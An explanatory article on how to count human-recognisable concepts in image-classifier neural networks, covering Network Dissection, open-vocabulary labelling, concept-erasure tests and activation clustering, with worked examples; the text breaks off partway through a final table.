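# Counting the human-recognisable concepts in a neural network without a fixed label list

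## What is being counted

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns one label from a list its designers chose, such as "hangar" or "ski resort". It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and some of them rise and fall with things that aren't on that list, such as wheels, fur, stripes or a blurred background. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have collected examples for over a decade, but counting them is harder. A researcher who checks the network against a fixed list of concepts, such as wheels and grass, can never count more concepts than the list contains. Without such a list, someone has to decide what qualifies as a concept and when two concepts are the same.

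### One photograph, one classifier

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied a network called VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A photograph of an airplane parked on an airfield, for example, passes through thirteen convolutional layers and then three layers of another type. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes on the results. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position of a coarse grid laid over the picture.

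The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 such sums, so it outputs 512 numbers at each position. Each sum is a neuron, though many authors call it a "channel" or "unit" in convolutional networks. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation, and the 512 activations together form the activation vector. To get a single vector for the whole photograph, one can take the average or the maximum of each neuron's activations over the grid.

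Neuron 150 in this layer tends to give high values over airplanes, although the training set had no airplane label. The nearest labels were airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway, and pictures of those places do not always show an airplane. Bau and colleagues then used the neuron alone, with a single cut-off, to detect airplanes in photographs from a different collection. Its accuracy was 85.6 per cent, with airplanes and other objects weighted equally.

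A layer can be read through directions as well as individual neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as a single detector. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took directions as the basic unit of a network in *Zoom In*, an essay on the classifier InceptionV1. Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations (0, 7, 3), and a direction has the weights (0, 0.6, 0.8). The direction's output is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.6. A single neuron is a direction with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a broader definition of a unit, which includes any function that turns an input into one number. Even three neurons allow infinitely many directions, so the method must specify how many to examine.

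A cluster is a group of inputs whose activation vectors lie close together. For example, a researcher might run ten thousand photographs through a network and treat each activation vector as a point in a space of 512 dimensions. One cluster may turn out to be mostly airplanes on tarmac, another mostly snow with fir trees, but clusters may not match anything people would name. Bíla and Farkaš (*In Search of Meaning*) clustered the activations of small networks trained on handwritten digits and compared the clusters with four visual concepts they had picked. Auxiliary classifiers identified membership of the clusters more accurately than presence of the concepts. This is roughly what one would expect, since a cluster is compact by construction and the examples of a concept may be scattered.

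Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several apparently unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found another in the classifier ResNet-50, neuron 1660 of the penultimate layer, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. To check whether the two classes share a pattern, such as a texture, they worked out which neurons of the preceding layer drove the response to each class. If one shared pattern were responsible, the two sets of contributions should be similar. Their cosine similarity was 0.47, where 1 means the same direction, and Hesse and colleagues had set the cut-off for "different" at 0.5. The margin is thin, but the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly are convincing enough evidence that it responds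 to two different things.

One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. (A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the network represents.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea on small artificial networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has a version small enough to do by hand, with three colours in two neurons:

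- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These are three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. The reading for each colour is the dot product of the activation vector with that colour's arrow, with negative results replaced by zero. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for green and blue, which become 0, so the reading is exact. Red and green together each come back at half strength. All three together cancel to (0, 0), the same vector as no colour at all. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse this arrangement and conclude that such storage works when features seldom occur together. They also warn against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone. If two features are aligned with two neurons and then both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the features' directions remain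 perpendicular.

### What makes a concept recognisable

Bíla and Farkaš define a visual concept as a recurring pattern, recognisable to humans, that is present across the data. A pattern can meet this definition even if people had no word for it beforehand. Olah and colleagues, for example, describe neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which seems to help find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. They had not expected such neurons and were confused at first, though the idea later seemed simple. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) found a concept for the blaze on a dog's face, for which the standard object-part annotations had no label of the right size.

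Other authors do not require a concept to be recognisable to humans. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call any distinct, reusable unit of information a concept, whether or not it has a natural human description. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) defines a concept as whatever information activates a given neuron. On that definition, the number of concepts equals the number of neurons, so the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512.

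Counting only human-recognisable concepts leaves out features that a network can use but people can't see. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) isolated some of these in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They trained a classifier on small medical images, then altered each training image it had classified correctly, by at most 4/255 of the pixel range, until the classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They relabelled each altered image as that class and trained a new network on only these images. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like the old one with scrambled labels, so a network that depended on what radiologists can see should learn nothing useful from it. On unaltered images with the correct labels, the new network scored 81.62 per cent on a pneumonia task where guessing gives 50, and 59.24 per cent on a tissue task where guessing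 gives 11.

So patterns that people cannot make out carried information about the class, and the original classifier was using them. The images were only 32 pixels square and the networks were all of one type, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, speculates that useful concepts humans do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do. A count of recognisable concepts excludes all the concepts humans do not use, and how much of the model this leaves unexplained is a question of completeness.

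The border between human and machine concepts can move. For Freiesleben, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" would not have qualified a hundred years ago. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes moving the border deliberately by coining reusable words for machine concepts.

### Whether the network has learned "airplane"

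Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that the claim that neuron 150 shows the network has learned the concept "airplane" already contains a human interpretation. He uses a distinction, going back to Frege, between a concept's extension, which is the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning, which for "airplane" includes having wings and being a machine that flies. For neuron 150, we can observe only part of an extension, namely some images or image regions where its activation is high, and many meanings fit that part. Räz writes that the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane. He traces the problem to Quine, who called it the indeterminacy of reference.

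A fixed label list adds another problem, which is that the closest label on the list may still be wrong. Bau and colleagues labelled their neurons with Network Dissection, which picks the best match from a set of named concepts. Letting people look at the images and answer in their own words removes this problem, but not the one raised by the shiny tube.

Someone who only wants a count can reduce this uncertainty by testing neuron 150 on pipelines, railway tankers and camouflaged biplanes. Räz suggests checking a concept with several independent methods, and building artificial image sets in which the intermediate parts are also labelled. Each test rules out some interpretations but leaves others. An accuracy of 85.6 per cent also leaves the concept uncertain, because about one judgement in seven is wrong, and the errors may be exactly the cases where "airplane" and "shiny tube" give different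 answers.

Freiesleben asks for a second kind of evidence. On his account, a part of the network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it takes away the concept's role in the prediction. Bau and colleagues removed the four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort", which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy on that class fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the network uses these neurons, but it does not settle what they represent, because removing a detector of white slopes would lower accuracy just as much as removing a detector of snow.

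A careful count therefore states its result as a fact about people and a network together, such as "People could tell what 24 of these 40 candidates respond to." Räz's argument applies to the claim that the network has learned 24 concepts, but not to this one.

### Candidates, recognised concepts and distinct concepts

The "number of concepts" can mean the number of candidates, recognised concepts or distinct concepts. A candidate is a cluster, neuron or direction that a method proposes, before anyone has tested it. A recognised concept is a candidate for which people can identify what it responds to at a rate above chance and above controls. A distinct concept is a recognised concept that remains after the analyst merges duplicates.

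It is easy to confuse these counts in published figures. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) lists between 545 and 1,305 "unique" features for each of six vision models. They come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a set of directions of which only a few are active for any one input. These features are only candidates, because they were counted after a filter removed overly dense ones, and the test on people was a separate experiment. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) comes closer to counting recognised concepts. Paid workers wrote their own label for each neuron and marked which of its top images fitted, and around 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer passed the threshold of 75 per cent fitting images. Merging neurons with the same meaning can shrink the total much further. Freiesleben notes that in one ResNet up to 37 neurons can be linked to "airplane".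 Those 37 neurons would add 37 to a count of neurons with a recognisable meaning, but only 1 to a count of meanings.

An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can drift. A method proposes 40 candidates in one layer. People look at the images for each and can make sense of 24:

| What people recognised | Candidates |
|---|---|
| dog face | 7 |
| wheel | 5 |
| grass | 4 |
| sky | 3 |
| stripes | 2 |
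| printed text | 1 |
| window | 1 |
| blurred background | 1 |

That makes 40 candidates, 24 recognised concepts and 8 distinct ones, all from one run on one layer. These counts can change even when the network does not. If the seven dog faces are three terriers, two hounds and two puppies, and the analyst decides to keep those groups separate, the distinct total rises to 10. Or suppose that three of the 16 failures were polysemantic, and a different method splits each into two clean directions: clock and cauliflower, cat face and car front, wheel and grass. There are then 43 candidates and 30 recognised concepts. With all the dogs merged again, the distinct total is 12, because wheel and grass were already on the list.

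### What a count is relative to

The count depends on the layer. Bau and colleagues matched neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to 51 object classes and 22 object parts. Two layers earlier, with the same images and list of labels, they matched neurons to 28 object classes and 25 parts. Anyone reporting a count for the whole network has to state which layers it covers and whether a concept found in several of them, such as a wheel, counts once.

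The choice of images matters because a pattern that never appears in them cannot be found. Neuron 1660 responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, so it would look like a clock detector in a collection without cauliflowers.

The kind of unit also matters. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) began with a neuron whose top images showed apples, sports and some net-like patterns, and replaced it with two directions that each gave a coherent set of images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder, and the features scored substantially higher for showing a clear shared concept. An automated system did the rating in this small pilot, so the result is weak evidence of how many neurons or features people would recognise.

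There is no natural level of fineness, meaning how narrowly concepts are drawn. Räz uses the example of colour words. Languages divide the same palette of colour chips into different numbers of named colours, and when the number changes, the whole division shifts, including the colours that keep their names. It would be odd to ask which language has the right number. Whether to count "dog" as one concept or each breed separately is the same sort of choice.

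Finally, the count depends on how recognition is tested. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* asked some participants to click where a feature should appear in a new image and others to describe the feature in their own words. A person may well be able to click the right place but not describe the feature. A stricter threshold on either test gives a smaller count. Freiesleben adds that people are biased towards finding familiar concepts, especially in the strange synthetic images that some methods produce. Tests therefore need controls that contain nothing recognisable, to show how often people report a concept anyway.

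To count concepts, the analyst chooses a layer and a set of images and records the activation vectors. A method then groups or decomposes the vectors into candidate concepts, at a level of detail that someone has to choose. People examine the candidates alongside controls, and the analyst merges duplicates among the ones they recognise. The analyst repeats the procedure with another random seed and other images to see which concepts recur and to estimate how many were missed. Finally, the analyst checks how much of the network's behaviour the finished list can account for.

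## Counting with a fixed label list

Counting without a list is meant to improve on Network Dissection, the method that matched VGG-16's neurons to named concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017) as an automatic substitute for asking people what each neuron responds to. A longer account of the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), points out that asking people becomes impractical for very large networks.

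### How the method scores a neuron

The list comes from Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), a collection of labelled pictures that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Most of the pictures have labels for individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture. The team merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", removed 29 words that seemed too general (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten samples, which left 1,197 concepts. The published breakdown is 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, so presumably some words appear in more than one category.

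To score a neuron, the method first runs all the pictures through the network and records the neuron's activation at every grid position. It then finds the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, and uses this as the neuron's threshold. The grid is much coarser than the picture, so the method enlarges the map of activations to full size by interpolation and keeps the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask. Each concept has a mask too, made of the pixels with that label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

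IoU = pixels in both masks ÷ pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 200 pixels, the mask for "airplane" covers 300, and they share 40. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 40 = 460 pixels, so the IoU is 40/460, or about 0.087. The cut-off is 0.04, so the neuron passes as an airplane detector, even though four fifths of its mask lies outside the airplane mask. It would still pass with 20 shared pixels (20/480 is about 0.042). The real calculation adds up the pixels over many pictures before dividing, but scores like 0.087 are normal. The airplane neuron in VGG-16, neuron 150, has an IoU of 0.09 in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues.

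A neuron can match several concepts, in which case only its best match counts. The number of "unique detectors" is the number of different concepts matched to at least one neuron. This roughly counts distinct concepts, but the labels determine both what counts as recognisable and which neurons are duplicates.

### The published counts

The 2017 paper presents its comparisons between networks as charts. The accompanying conference slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, also titled *Network Dissection*, give exact numbers for AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on 365 kinds of scene. Of the 256 neurons in conv5, its last convolutional layer, 81 passed as object detectors, and together they matched 40 different objects. Neurons 144 and 200, for example, both matched "mountain". These figures cover only objects, so any textures, parts or colours would be additional.

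In 2020 Bau and colleagues changed the method. They used 1,825 concepts, took the masks from a segmentation model (a network that labels every pixel of a picture) instead of human annotators, and set each neuron's threshold at the top 1 per cent of its activations. They kept the cut-off at 4 per cent.

| Network and layer | Neurons | Concepts on the list | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
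| AlexNet, conv5 | 256 | 1,197 | 40 objects (other types not included) |
| VGG-16, conv5_1 | 512 | 1,825 | 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials, 8 colours |
| VGG-16, conv5_3 | 512 | 1,825 | 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials, 8 colours |

The two VGG-16 rows total 70 and 93 concepts and are comparable with each other. AlexNet's 40 objects and VGG-16's 51 don't show that VGG-16 has more object concepts, because the list, the masks and the threshold all changed between the two studies.

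Comparisons within one study are safer. Zhou and colleagues ranked the last convolutional layers of five networks by number of unique detectors, from most to fewest: ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided each count by the number of neurons in the layer, VGG came first. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on single objects, probably because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input had no colour.

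### Rotating the neuron axes

Bau and colleagues also used the count to test whether it makes sense to label single neurons. Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of neurons looked just as meaningful as the neurons themselves. If so, a neuron's label would be somewhat arbitrary.

The test used the 256 neurons of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Bau and colleagues multiplied every activation vector by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the space and preserves lengths and angles. Each coordinate of the rotated vector is a mixture of the original neurons. They scored these 256 mixtures against Broden as they had scored the neurons. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent, though it should have stayed about the same if each direction were as likely as any other to match a concept. Partial rotations gave smaller drops.

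The rotation does not limit what the network can compute. Let f(x) be the activation vector of picture x and g the rest of the network, so the original output is g(f(x)). A network that receives Qf(x) can rotate it back first and compute g(QᵀQf(x)), which is the same output. Zhou and colleagues also tested this by freezing the lower layers of an AlexNet, rotating their output, and training the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for the same procedure without the rotation. They repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene network and an object network, and the count fell in both.

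This is strong evidence that the neurons of these networks line up with nameable things far better than random directions do. It is harder to use as evidence of how many concepts the layer contains, because the rotation preserves the layer's information but cuts the count to a fifth. It also leaves open whether carefully chosen directions would line up with nameable things better than neurons do.

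In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found that a weighted combination of neurons marked out a concept better, on average, than the best single neuron. They reasoned that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than the number of concepts a network may need to make sense of a complicated scene, so at least some concepts must be spread over several neurons. For each Broden concept, they learned one weight per neuron so that the weighted sum of the thresholded activations marked out the concept's pixels. On pictures held back from training, this sum did up to four times as well as the best single neuron for some colours. In AlexNet's conv5, marking out parts and materials worked best with about 8 neurons, objects with 16 and colours with 128. Many neurons also contributed to several concepts.

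A count based on single neurons therefore misses some concepts the layer encodes. But Net2Vec can only find concepts labelled in Broden, because it learns the weights from labelled examples. Marking out regions requires pixel labels, which only 682 of the concepts have.

### How the list and the cut-off shape the count

With Broden, the count cannot exceed 1,197, and a layer of 256 neurons lowers that limit to 256 because each neuron keeps only one label. AlexNet's 40 objects are far below both limits, but the list can hold the count down even when it is far below the limit. When Bau and colleagues widened conv5 from 256 to 768 neurons and retrained the network, they found many more unique detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, did not add a significant number. They suggested that AlexNet might be unable to separate more concepts, or that more would not help it recognise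 scenes. Another possibility is that the extra neurons responded to new patterns that Broden had no labels for, which would produce the same count.

The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that changing it changes the number of detectors, but report that the ranking of the networks stays stable. This stability helps with comparing networks, but not much with counting concepts. If the cut-off were 0.10, neuron 150 would no longer be an airplane detector. At 0.12, one of AlexNet's two mountain neurons would drop out (they score 0.13 and 0.11), which would lower the total number of detectors by one but leave the number of unique detectors unchanged.

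The activation threshold also matters, because it makes it harder for a neuron to match a concept that covers many pixels. If a colour fills a fifth of all the pixels in the collection, a neuron can fail the 2017 rule even when its mask never strays outside that colour. The mask covers 0.5 per cent of pixels under that rule, so the IoU is at most 0.5/20 = 0.025. Under the 2020 rule the mask covers 1 per cent, so the IoU can reach 0.05 and the neuron passes.

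If the pattern a neuron responds to is not on the list and overlaps with nothing on it, the neuron falls below the cut-off and the method treats it as uninterpretable, as Bau and colleagues warn. Otherwise the neuron gets the closest label, even if it fits poorly. In one AlexNet layer, people described a neuron as responding to horizontal lines, but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". For another neuron, people wrote "windows", but the method labelled it with the texture "chequered". One neuron in GoogLeNet responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, which is close to the "shiny tube" that Räz worried about.

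Zhou and colleagues compared labels from Network Dissection, which come from a fixed list, with phrases written by people. They took the 194 of 256 neurons in the conv5 layer of a scene-trained AlexNet that people had been able to describe, and asked raters whether a given phrase fitted most of the neuron's top image patches. Phrases written by people got 91 per cent positive votes and Network Dissection's labels got 71 per cent. In the first layer, where neurons respond to simple colours and textures, the figures were 82 and 37 per cent. For texture neurons in conv5 they were 96 and 39 per cent, so people could agree on what these neurons responded to, but the list mostly lacked a good word for it.

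### Open vocabularies

The obvious remedy is a longer list. Human annotators cannot mark every pixel for every word in the dictionary, but newer "open-vocabulary" segmentation models can assign each pixel a word from any list the user types in. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses such a model to make the masks. It also allows a neuron's label to be a logical formula of up to three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". For each neuron, the method divides the activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searches for the formula with the highest IoU in each range. La Rosa and Gilpin wanted to describe neurons rather than count concepts, but a count could use the same matches.

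On a scene classifier with 512 neurons, the machine-made masks did about as well as the human ones. In the strongest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the open vocabulary and 0.070 with human labels. The advantage was clearer for a classifier of bird species. The bird pictures had no suitable human masks, so the older approach used a labelled collection of everyday scenes instead, and some of its best matches for the bird neurons were "pool table" and "car". With a list of species, colours and body parts, the average IoU in the strongest range rose from 0.052 to 0.077, and people rated the labels as much more relevant to the task.

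These are real improvements, though an average of 0.077 is still a loose fit. The labels were also less consistent than one would expect from the similar scores. La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two sets of labels for the scene classifier, both drawn from the same list of words. In the weakest range 86 per cent agreed, but only 56 per cent did in the strongest, which matters most for deciding what a neuron detects. Some disagreements were harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others were errors by the segmentation model, which tended to mistake vertical tanks for arcade machines.

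Missing labels were a problem here too. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, which were not on the list, and both approaches gave it labels like "trade name" instead. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concept and made new masks, and the IoU went up. This was a sensible repair, but it worked because a person had looked at the neuron's pictures and recognised the pattern without the list.

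La Rosa and Gilpin would have liked to start with a list of something like the 10,000 most common words in English, but this would take too much memory. The segmentation model computes a score for every word at every pixel before it picks one. At four bytes per score, 10,000 words would need over ten gigabytes for a single image of 512 by 512 pixels.

Fixed lists have problems that more memory would not solve. The model must give each pixel a name from the list, so anything unlisted gets a wrong name and corrupts the mask for that name. Entries such as "other" and "background" help only if the model learned to use them in training. If a long list includes both "animal" and "cat", the model must choose one of them for every cat, and the choice depends on its training data. Adding a word can also change the masks of unrelated words. These models learned from captions like "a photo of a dog",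 so they are good at objects but weak on abstract patterns, which people also tend to leave off lists.

### Testing whether a vocabulary is large enough

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, propose a way to test whether a list covers what a network relies on. They erase every listed concept from the activation vector and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. If it doesn't, the classifier must have been relying on something outside the list. Their score, α, is the share of images for which the prediction changes.

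To do this, they need a direction for each word. They get it from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions that represents both as vectors in the same space. They learn a linear map from the classifier's activation vectors to CLIP's space, erase the concepts there, and use a second map to carry the result back. One of their three erasure methods replaces the original vector with the closest vector perpendicular to all the erased directions. For example, if two concepts lie along the first and second axes, erasing both from (3, 4, 1) gives (0, 0, 1). If the classifier still outputs "ship", the third coordinate was enough to produce that answer.

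Canizales and colleagues began with about 13,000 words that are frequent in image captions. They dropped words without a clear meaning of their own, near-synonyms and words too close to the class names, which left 1,500. Then they ranked these by how strongly they registered on average in the model's vectors, and tested lists of different lengths taken from the top. For CLIP itself, used as a classifier with ten classes of animals and objects, the results were:

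- With 50 words, α was 0.875 under one erasure method and below 0.5 under the other two.
- With 150 words, α was at least 0.75 under all three.
- With 250 or more, α was highest, but working out all the explanations could take too long.

When they instead ranked the words by how often they appeared in captions, 150 words gave less than 0.375 under two of the methods, and reaching 0.75 took 650 words. Their final lists had between 150 and 300 words, depending on the model. They describe which concepts an ideal vocabulary should contain, and how many, as an open question.

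The test can catch a list that is too short. A high α is harder to interpret, because erasing enough directions will disrupt any classifier. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, so once a list contains 512 independent directions, the perpendicular method reduces every vector to zero, whatever the words mean. The classifier then gives the same answer for every picture, and with ten equally common classes about nine predictions in ten will change. A long enough list of irrelevant nouns would probably pass. At 150 words the choice of words still matters, since the frequent words did poorly. But the better list consists of the words with the strongest readings, so erasing them may just remove more of the vector. A comparison with equally strong directions that have no names would help to show whether the words' meanings matter or only how much of the vector is removed.

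A word on a list may count as a good explanation of a network's answers even if it doesn't describe what the network detects. Canizales and colleagues used the 150-word list to look for small sets of concepts that explain CLIP's correct answers on satellite photographs. For fields of annual crops, two of the five explanations that applied to the most pictures were "fairy" and "coal".

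## Grouping activations by clustering

Clustering needs no label list, because people look at the groups only after an algorithm has formed them. The analyst still has to choose which part of a picture each vector describes, and either how many groups to make or how tightly packed a group must be. In the published studies, these choices considerably change the number of candidate concepts.

### What to cluster

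The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid of positions, so ten thousand photographs give 1.96 million activation vectors, or ten thousand if the analyst first averages over the grid.

When each photograph gets one vector, the vector for an airplane on tarmac under a blue sky averages all three. If most airplanes in the collection stand on tarmac, clustering will probably produce one cluster for "airplane on tarmac" and none for either part alone. Small objects barely affect the average, so using one vector per photograph can hide them completely.

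Clustering the grid positions separately, as patches, can separate the airplane from the tarmac, but it tends to miss anything that depends on the layout of the whole photograph. The patches aren't fully isolated either, because the activations at one position depend on a region of the photograph much larger than one grid cell. A position over the tarmac may still respond to the wing next to it.

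Analysts can also cut each picture into segments and run each segment through the network with the rest of the picture blanked out. A segment can be as small as a wheel or as large as a car, but if the segmentation never separates wheels from cars, no cluster of wheels can form. The network also has to process single fragments enlarged to full size, which its training did not include.

### k-means and its alternatives

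Most of the methods below use k-means. The analyst chooses a number K, and the algorithm looks for K centres, μ₁ to μ_K, and assigns every vector xᵢ to one of them. Its objective is to make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here c(i) is the cluster of vector i, so J adds up the squared distances between the vectors and their centres. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick K starting centres, for example K of the vectors at random.
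2. Assign each vector to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Neither step can increase J, so the procedure always ends. It may not find the best solution, and different starting points can give different clusters.

Suppose one neuron has the activations 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 15 for six pictures, the number of clusters K is 2, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. The first round puts 1 in its own cluster and the other five activations in a second cluster, whose centre moves to their mean, 8.2. In the second round, 2 and 3 are closer to 1 than to 8.2, so the clusters become {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 15}, with centres 2 and 12. Further rounds change nothing, and J, the sum of squared distances from the activations to their cluster centres, is 16. With K = 3, the best split puts 15 on its own and lowers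 J to 2.5. With K = 6, every picture is its own cluster and J is 0. Since the lowest possible J never rises as K grows, the analyst needs another rule to choose K.

A common variant compares vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) then count as identical.

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Under Ward's rule, for instance, the closest two are those whose merger increases J the least. In the example, 1, 2 and 3 merge, as do 10 and 11, then 15 joins the second group, and then the two groups merge. The result is a tree, which the analyst can cut at any height to get between one and six clusters. The analyst doesn't have to set K in advance, but choosing where to cut the tree also sets the number of clusters. The method gives the same tree on every run,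 though it needs a lot of computation when there are many vectors.

Density-based clustering finds crowded regions separated by sparse ones, and it can leave vectors out as noise. A simple version might link activations that are at most 1.5 apart and keep any group of two or more. This gives {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11} and discards 15. Raising the permitted gap to 4 adds 15 to the second group. HDBSCAN, a widely used density-based algorithm, compares many levels of density and favours groups that persist across them, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a gap but must still set the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of three, 10 and 11 alone would no longer form a cluster.

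### Early methods

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, hypothesised that populations of neurons, rather than single neurons, represent the parts of objects. They clustered the population activity and called the clusters "visual concepts". The image patches in each cluster looked very similar, and together the clusters covered whole objects, whereas human annotators typically mark only a few key points. Some clusters responded to several parts that look alike. If the front and back wheels of a car share a cluster, for example, the method gives one candidate where a list of parts has two, which is arguably better for counting visual patterns.

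Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), by Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), clusters image segments. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), describes the procedure and builds on it. ACE divides pictures into segments by colour, enlarges each segment to full size, runs it through the network up to one chosen layer and groups the results with k-means. It deliberately makes more clusters than it needs, usually 25, and then drops those with too few pictures. The analyst therefore sets an upper limit on the number of concepts before examining the network.

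Kowal and colleagues found that colour segments covered about 2 per cent of the picture on average at each of four layers of ResNet50. The last of these layers takes in much larger regions than the first, so segments of a fixed size are unlikely to suit both.

### Neural Activation Patterns

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, clustered whole pictures. They used HDBSCAN rather than k-means because nobody knows in advance how many concepts a layer has, and they kept the default minimum cluster size of five. They chose the finest clusters in HDBSCAN's tree because the coarser ones were hard to understand by eye. Before clustering, they divided each neuron's activations by their largest absolute value, so that a neuron ranging from 0 to 10 would not outweigh one ranging from 0 to 1.

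They also removed information about position, because an animal is still an animal wherever it appears in the picture. They tried four ways of summarising each neuron's grid: its maximum, its minimum and maximum, its mean, and its mean and standard deviation. The two summaries that used the mean gave the most clusters, and keeping the full grid gave the fewest.

The choice of summary can change the number of candidates, even with the same network and pictures. In one test on an early layer of the classifier Inception V3, many of the pictures had an artificial white background. With the maximum, these formed one cluster together with pictures that merely contained bright areas. With the mean, they formed three clusters. Adding the standard deviation put most of them into a single cluster without the other bright pictures.

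HDBSCAN also gave more clusters, and generally finer ones, when Bäuerle and colleagues supplied more pictures. The minimum cluster size of five makes this likely, because a pattern found in three of every thousand pictures has too few members to form a cluster in a set of one thousand, but about thirty in a set of ten thousand. The clusters also depended on which pictures were used. In a small network, a cluster of night scenes appeared with the training pictures but not with the test pictures.

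Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine learning practitioners to give short titles to the clusters in their illustrations, to see whether people understood them. The titles mostly agreed, for example on "butterflies" and "straight line". This was an informal study of selected clusters, so we cannot infer from it what share of all clusters people would recognise. Bäuerle and colleagues also state that their patterns alone cannot provide a complete set of a model's concepts.

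### The Visual Concept Connectome

Kowal and colleagues ask directly, "How many concepts exist in a network?" Their Visual Concept Connectome is a graph whose nodes are clusters and whose edges show how much a cluster in one layer contributes to a cluster in a later layer. They build a separate graph for each class, such as "tow truck", in four steps:

1. **Segmentation.** At the deepest chosen layer, they cluster the grid positions of each picture to divide it into regions. They then subdivide every region using the activations of the next chosen layer down, and repeat this until they reach the earliest one. An automatic score sets the number of regions each time.
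2. **Clustering.** They blank out everything except one segment, enlarge it, run it through the network to the layer that produced it and average over the grid. For each layer, k-means then sorts the segments from all the pictures into 25 clusters.
3. **Pruning.** They remove clusters with too few pictures.
4. **Linking.** For each earlier cluster, they train a linear classifier to tell its segments from random pictures, which gives a direction. They then take the segments of a later cluster and estimate whether a small step in that direction would bring each one closer to the later cluster's centre. The strength of the link is the share of segments for which it would.

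Researchers can use the links to follow a concept through the network. In VGG-16, for example, a cluster of wheels and a cluster of asphalt contribute to a later cluster of wheels on the road.

The segments grow with depth, as expected. In ResNet50 they cover an average of 4 per cent of the picture in the first of four layers and 48 per cent in the last. To check that the clusters matter to the network, Kowal and colleagues subtracted one randomly chosen cluster direction from the activations at each layer. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. They did not test whether people could recognise the clusters, so all their counts are of candidate concepts.

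The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* gives the average number of clusters per class left after pruning in two versions of ResNet50:

| Layer | Trained on ImageNet labels | Trained on pictures and captions (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
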